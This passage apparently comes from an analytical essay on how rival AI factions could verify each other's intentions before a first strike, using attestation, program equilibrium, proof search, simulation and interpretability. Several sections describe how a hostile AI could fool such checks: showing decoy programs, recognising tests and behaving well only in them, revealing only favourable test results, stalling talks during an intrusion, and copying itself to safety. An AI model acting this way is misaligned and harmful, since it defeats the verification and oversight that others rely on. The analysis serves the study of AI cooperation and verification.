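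Disclosure can be slow because AI models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte and takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. A could wait that long during the missile's flight, when it has 20 minutes to decide, but not during the network attack, when it has one second.

Hardware attestation can help A confirm that B is running the software it disclosed. A secure part of B's chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded software, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and A compares it with the fingerprint of the disclosed software. If the chip computed the fingerprint when it loaded the software, it can sign and send it in a fraction of a second.

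But attestation covers only the chips that take part, and B may have others running something else. B also owns the hardware, so it may be able to extract the key. To count B's chips, A would need inspectors, satellite images or measurements of power use, which take hours or days however fast A thinks.

Fast reasoning saves the most time on inference, since A can study the disclosed software as quickly as it can think. How long binding takes depends on the promise. B could change its software within seconds so that a weapon requires A's consent to fire, but it could dismantle the weapon only as fast as its machinery allows.

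### A prisoner's dilemma between programs

Game theorists have studied an ideal version of this check, in which each side can read the other's program perfectly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
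| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two simply choose a move, each gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Now suppose each side submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other's code first. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. The programs match, so both cooperate and each side gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither side can gain by changing only its own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called such a pair a program equilibrium.

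Reading the code has the same effect as retaliating with no reaction lag, because A's program responds to a planned defection before the defection can do any harm.

This equilibrium is fragile because the programs would defect against each other if one contained an extra space or comment. Two factions that wrote their software separately would never produce identical programs.

### Cooperation by proof

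*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof of cooperation instead of checking for an exact copy of itself. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

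Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it seems likely that they would wait for each other until both gave up. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this question wrong at first. The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

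Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This implication follows from their code, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The programs don't need identical code and can even be written in different programming languages.

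In the basic version, a FairBot may search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch showed that the two programs still cooperate when each searches only proofs up to a fixed number of characters, as long as both limits are high enough. The two limits can differ.

A bounded search can still take far too long for a crisis. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call such a search computationally impractical, and worked out without running the programs what they would do. Speed helps little if a program tries every string of symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a program that works 1,000 times as fast can search strings less than two characters longer in the same time. Proof-finding software uses better methods, and B could also write a proof in advance and send it with its code. A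 would then only have to check the proof, which is much quicker than finding one.

The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof is the same as before, with cooperation and defection swapped. Each program finds a proof that the other will defect, and defects because of it. Against a program that works like FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and the other program defects.

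Real factions would estimate probabilities instead of searching for formal proofs, so this result may not carry over. It still suggests that checking only for signs of attack is dangerous. If A and B each plan to strike once sure that the other will, evidence of these plans may convince each side that the other will strike. Checking for a peaceful outcome that both sides would keep to is safer.

### Cooperation by simulation

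A could also run B's program to see what it does. But if B's program responds by running A's, which runs B's again, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018) solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the move. Eventually one of the nested copies cooperates without running another program, and each program above it copies that move.

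If the small probability is 5%, the chain runs an average of 19 simulations before it ends. At 10 milliseconds per simulation, the chain takes about 0.2 seconds on average, with a 0.6% chance of lasting a second or more. If each simulation has to reproduce a minute of the rival's reasoning, the average is 19 minutes, almost all the time A has during a missile's flight.

A higher probability of cooperating outright would shorten the chain but make the program easier to exploit. At 5%, a rival that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.1, compared with 2 if it cooperates. At 50%, it would also get 2 by defecting, so the rival would have no reason to cooperate. A faction that cooperates without checking the rival first leaves itself open to attack, and even a 5% risk of that could be too high.

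The two sides can use different methods to verify each other's intentions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent and one that searches for proofs can cooperate with each other.

A third faction makes simulation harder. If every program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the total can grow without limit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Rival factions would have to agree on a source for those numbers before a crisis.

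### How well language models read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict behaviour from code. The models read 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best and was right 88% of the time on code without comments or meaningful class names, and 84% of the time when the researchers scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

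Newer models may well be more accurate, but even 88% accuracy would remove much of A's uncertainty. Suppose A puts the probability of an attack at 51%, as it did after six readings in the crisis example. It then reads B's program and judges it correctly 88% of the time, whether B is hostile or peaceful. A peaceful verdict lowers the probability to 12%, and a hostile one raises it to 88%. With the losses used earlier and a launch threshold of 57%, A's expected loss falls from 51 units to about 29.

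The check can also start a war by provoking a faction that would otherwise have waited. A started at 51%, below its threshold for striking, but with the check it strikes a peaceful B 12% of the time because it misreads B's program. If A had started at 60%, it would have struck without a check, and the same check would have prevented 88% of its mistaken strikes. An imperfect check is therefore most useful for restraining a faction that is already about to attack.

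In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs that could read the opponent's code. Over ten rounds, each agent rewrote its program after seeing the one its opponent had used in the previous round. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others that they could deceive wherever it helped.

Only the agents permitted to deceive often wrote programs meant to mislead. They somewhat exploited the cooperative agents but did not do much better than their opponents overall. In a simulation of which agents would spread over time, those that only maximised their payoff took over in one game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Being able to read code therefore did not guarantee cooperation.

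The programs also examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents could rely on past behaviour. A faction in its first serious crisis with a rival would have no such history.

A model may also cooperate because the other player seems similar to it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, eight of nine models defected almost every time in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine switched to full cooperation once the reported similarity reached 60 to 80%. Some cooperated much less when the same information emphasised differences instead of common features. If A behaved like these models, B could gain by exaggerating its similarity to A, so A would have to verify B's claims of similarity too.

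### What a faction could check in 2026

Proving properties of ordinary software now takes much less work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. Duclaux and colleagues also used Claude models to write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics behind their results, in about two months.

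A proof about a program can show, for example, that it will not crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "intends to attack" for the parameters of a neural network. The network may also behave differently depending on its instructions, its memory and what it has just observed. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld raises the same doubt about which programs one can prove anything about in practice.

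A could instead ask for proofs about the conventional software around B's network. B might be able to prove that the code controlling a weapon never fires it without a key that A holds. A would not need to understand B's network, provided attestation showed the code was running and B had no other way to fire the weapon.

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a neural network, which gives more direct but incomplete evidence about the network's intentions. They can sometimes identify internal activity that tends to accompany a behaviour such as deception. Even if A found no such activity in B's network, B might still be planning an attack in a form that A's tools did not recognise. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help agents reason about one another, but they say much work remains to connect their small programs with large neural networks.

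Partial evidence may be enough. In one experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs only a blurred view of their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this view removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was a kind it would cooperate with.

| Confidence required | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
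|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

Just below each of these levels, no fully cooperative equilibrium existed. The table covers views based on the programs' behavior. Views based on the structure of their code required only 7% transparency at the lowest of these confidence levels.

The exact figures apply only to this small set of programs, but the pattern is relevant to A. With a launch threshold of 57%, A stays at peace if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that B is not attacking. If A could retaliate later, its threshold would be 89%, and it would need only an 11% chance. A faction that can retaliate after an attack can therefore stay at peace while knowing much less about its rival.

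### Showing strength without showing weakness

B may refuse to disclose anything because it wants to hide its capabilities. Oesterheld tells Filan that trading firms usually keep their algorithms secret for a similar reason, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, show how war can occur even when both sides would gain from openness. In their example, two countries dispute territory. The second is strong, but the first does not know this and offers it too little. Inspectors could verify the second country's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

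Suppose a surprise attack on the weak point gains the first country 5 units, while an attack on the wrong place loses it 8. If it has to guess, it loses 1.5 units on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it can gain 5 for certain. The second country therefore refuses the inspection, and war follows if the first country thought the second was probably weak.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program is committed to doing the same and to carrying out an agreed settlement. Otherwise, the program withholds the information and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while being punished, including settlements where neither side could do better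 without the other doing worse.

The proof shows what ideal programs could achieve, but DiGiovanni and Clifton say current systems lack the necessary abilities. In a more practical version, a copy of A might run on a sealed computer on B's premises, inspect B, and send back a single word, "peaceful" or "hostile". B would have to trust that the word carried no hidden message, and A would have to trust that B had not tampered with the copy.

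### Decoys and selected evidence

B could also show A a peaceful program while running a different one. Something similar happened in an early programming tournament based on the prisoner's dilemma, where many programs decided whether to cooperate by looking for particular words in an opponent's code. Oesterheld recalls that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different move, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither side could see the other's program at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore defect. The result covers programs that do not choose randomly between strategies. It also applies to testing, because a program that recognises the tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere.

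Attestation makes it harder to swap programs, and A can make its tests harder to recognise. In the programs that Cooper and colleagues designed, a simulated copy cannot tell that it is in a simulation. Hiding the simulation is easy in a game with two moves but much harder in a crisis, where B may notice that A's simulation lacks details it would expect.

B could mislead A with genuine test results by choosing which ones to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and reveal only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing among results, the sender cannot persuade as well as it could if it were able to rule out extra tests.

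Speed makes this problem worse. Suppose a hostile system passes a test of peacefulness only 10% of the time. If B can secretly run the test 20 times, B has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass to show A. A can avoid this by choosing the questions itself, at random and only after B can no longer change its software.

### Talks as a delaying tactic

A hostile B might agree to a check only to gain time. In AISI's tests, intrusions took hours, and B could answer A's questions while carrying one out. A loses little by talking if it stops at the last moment when a response would still work, but B may be using the time to weaken that response.

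A could make the talks conditional on a freeze, in which B stops copying data and A stops its own preparations. B's answer would be evidence of its intentions. Suppose a peaceful B would accept 90% of the time and a hostile B 30%. If B accepts, the probability of an attack falls from 51% to 26%. If B refuses, it rises to 88%. A should therefore not propose a freeze that a peaceful rival might be unable to accept, for example because stopping halfway would corrupt its data.

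A freeze on copying is easy to see from outside, but B could continue an intrusion in secret, so A has to keep watching its own networks while it talks.

### Intentions that change after the check

Even an accurate check describes B only at one moment. Patell and Guest discuss two reasons why a state's promise of restraint may not last. Its leaders or their aims may change, and as the state grows more powerful, it may gain so much from breaking the promise that the original penalties no longer deter it.

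An AI faction could change faster than a government. B might retrain its network within hours of being checked, or read something that alters its plans without retraining. If B has a 1% chance of turning hostile each day, the chance that it is still peaceful after 69 days is about half.

Attestation can reveal that B has replaced its software, and A can then repeat the check, but attestation would not reveal that new information had changed B's mind. Patell and Guest suggest a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the threat difficult or impossible to carry out later. If B dismantled the weapons that could reach A's data centres, A would have less need to know what B wanted.

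A may also need reassurance for only a short time. Patell and Guest point out that a state's rivals might need its restraint to last only until they catch up. If A needs six hours to move copies of itself to safety, it only needs to know that B will not attack in that time.

### Committing before the other side can

A faction might refuse to take part because it does not want the results to influence it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) shows how even true information can benefit the side that provides it. In one example, a cautious player chooses the branch with the better guaranteed payoff, but switches when its opponent truthfully promises how it will move on the other branch. The switch raises the opponent's payoff from 2 to 3.

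A faction may also commit itself before it can learn anything about its rival. Program equilibrium permits lopsided bargains as well as fair ones. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B could publish a program that cooperates 60% of the time with a program that always cooperates, and always defects against any other. If A accepts, B gets 2.4 on average and A gets 1.2. If A refuses, it gets 1, so it does better to accept. But if A has already published the same kind of demand, both programs defect and each side gets 1.

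Suppose that if A waits, it gets a fair deal worth 2 if B has not committed itself, and 1.2 if B has. Committing immediately is then better for A unless it thinks the chance that B has already committed is more than two in three. If both sides committing led to a war worth −3 to each, A should commit immediately only if it thinks that chance is below about 9%.

Fast decisions make such clashes more likely. News of a commitment takes up to 100 milliseconds to cross the world. If A and B see the same opportunity and can each commit within 10 milliseconds, both may commit before either hears from the other. If each took a few seconds, and the exact time varied, one would usually learn of the other's commitment before making its own.

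A faction could avoid this by making its commitment conditional. Its program might demand a better share, but accept a fair deal for both sides if the other has made a matching demand. But a conditional commitment works only if the other side can read it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral promise produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and that conditional promises require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. A faction that refuses to look at its rival's program also rules out this solution.

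### When a check can prevent a strike

Verification can prevent a strike only if a trustworthy check is finished before the crisis or within the time available to decide. Both sides must also prefer peace once they know the result.

A and B may meet the second condition more easily than players in a prisoner's dilemma. A prefers peace even to a successful first strike, so it would attack only out of fear. If B has similar payoffs, both can stay at peace without a threat of punishment, as long as each has good evidence that the other will not attack. Each must be able to check the other's intentions, because A's confidence in B is little help if B still expects A to strike. Both checks must also finish before the shorter of their two decision times runs out.

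The result of the check could also make A prefer attacking to peace. Suppose the check reveals a flaw that would let A disable all of B's hardware and take over B's electricity supply. Attacking first would then leave A with 120 units of computing capacity, more than the 100 it keeps in peace, so the check would have caused the war.

If the threat is a missile, A has time for most of the five steps. It can question B, receive the terabyte of software in 80 seconds and still have more than 18 minutes to study it. But A has no reliable way to read B's intentions from its network and no time to inspect B's sites. A might become confident enough not to strike, but it could not be certain.

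In the network attack, A had one second, which was too short even to receive B's software. It could only repeat a small part of a check the two sides had completed earlier. If A had already studied the software and exchanged keys with B's chips, it could ask whether the same software was still running and get a signed answer in about a quarter of a second.

B could prepare an explanation in advance too. Before any crisis, it could send A a fingerprint of its maintenance schedule, which would reveal nothing about the schedule. When A noticed the copying, B could send the schedule, and A could confirm within milliseconds that it matched the fingerprint. This would prove that B had planned the copying before the crisis began, but not that the plan was innocent, since a patient attacker could have prepared the same schedule.
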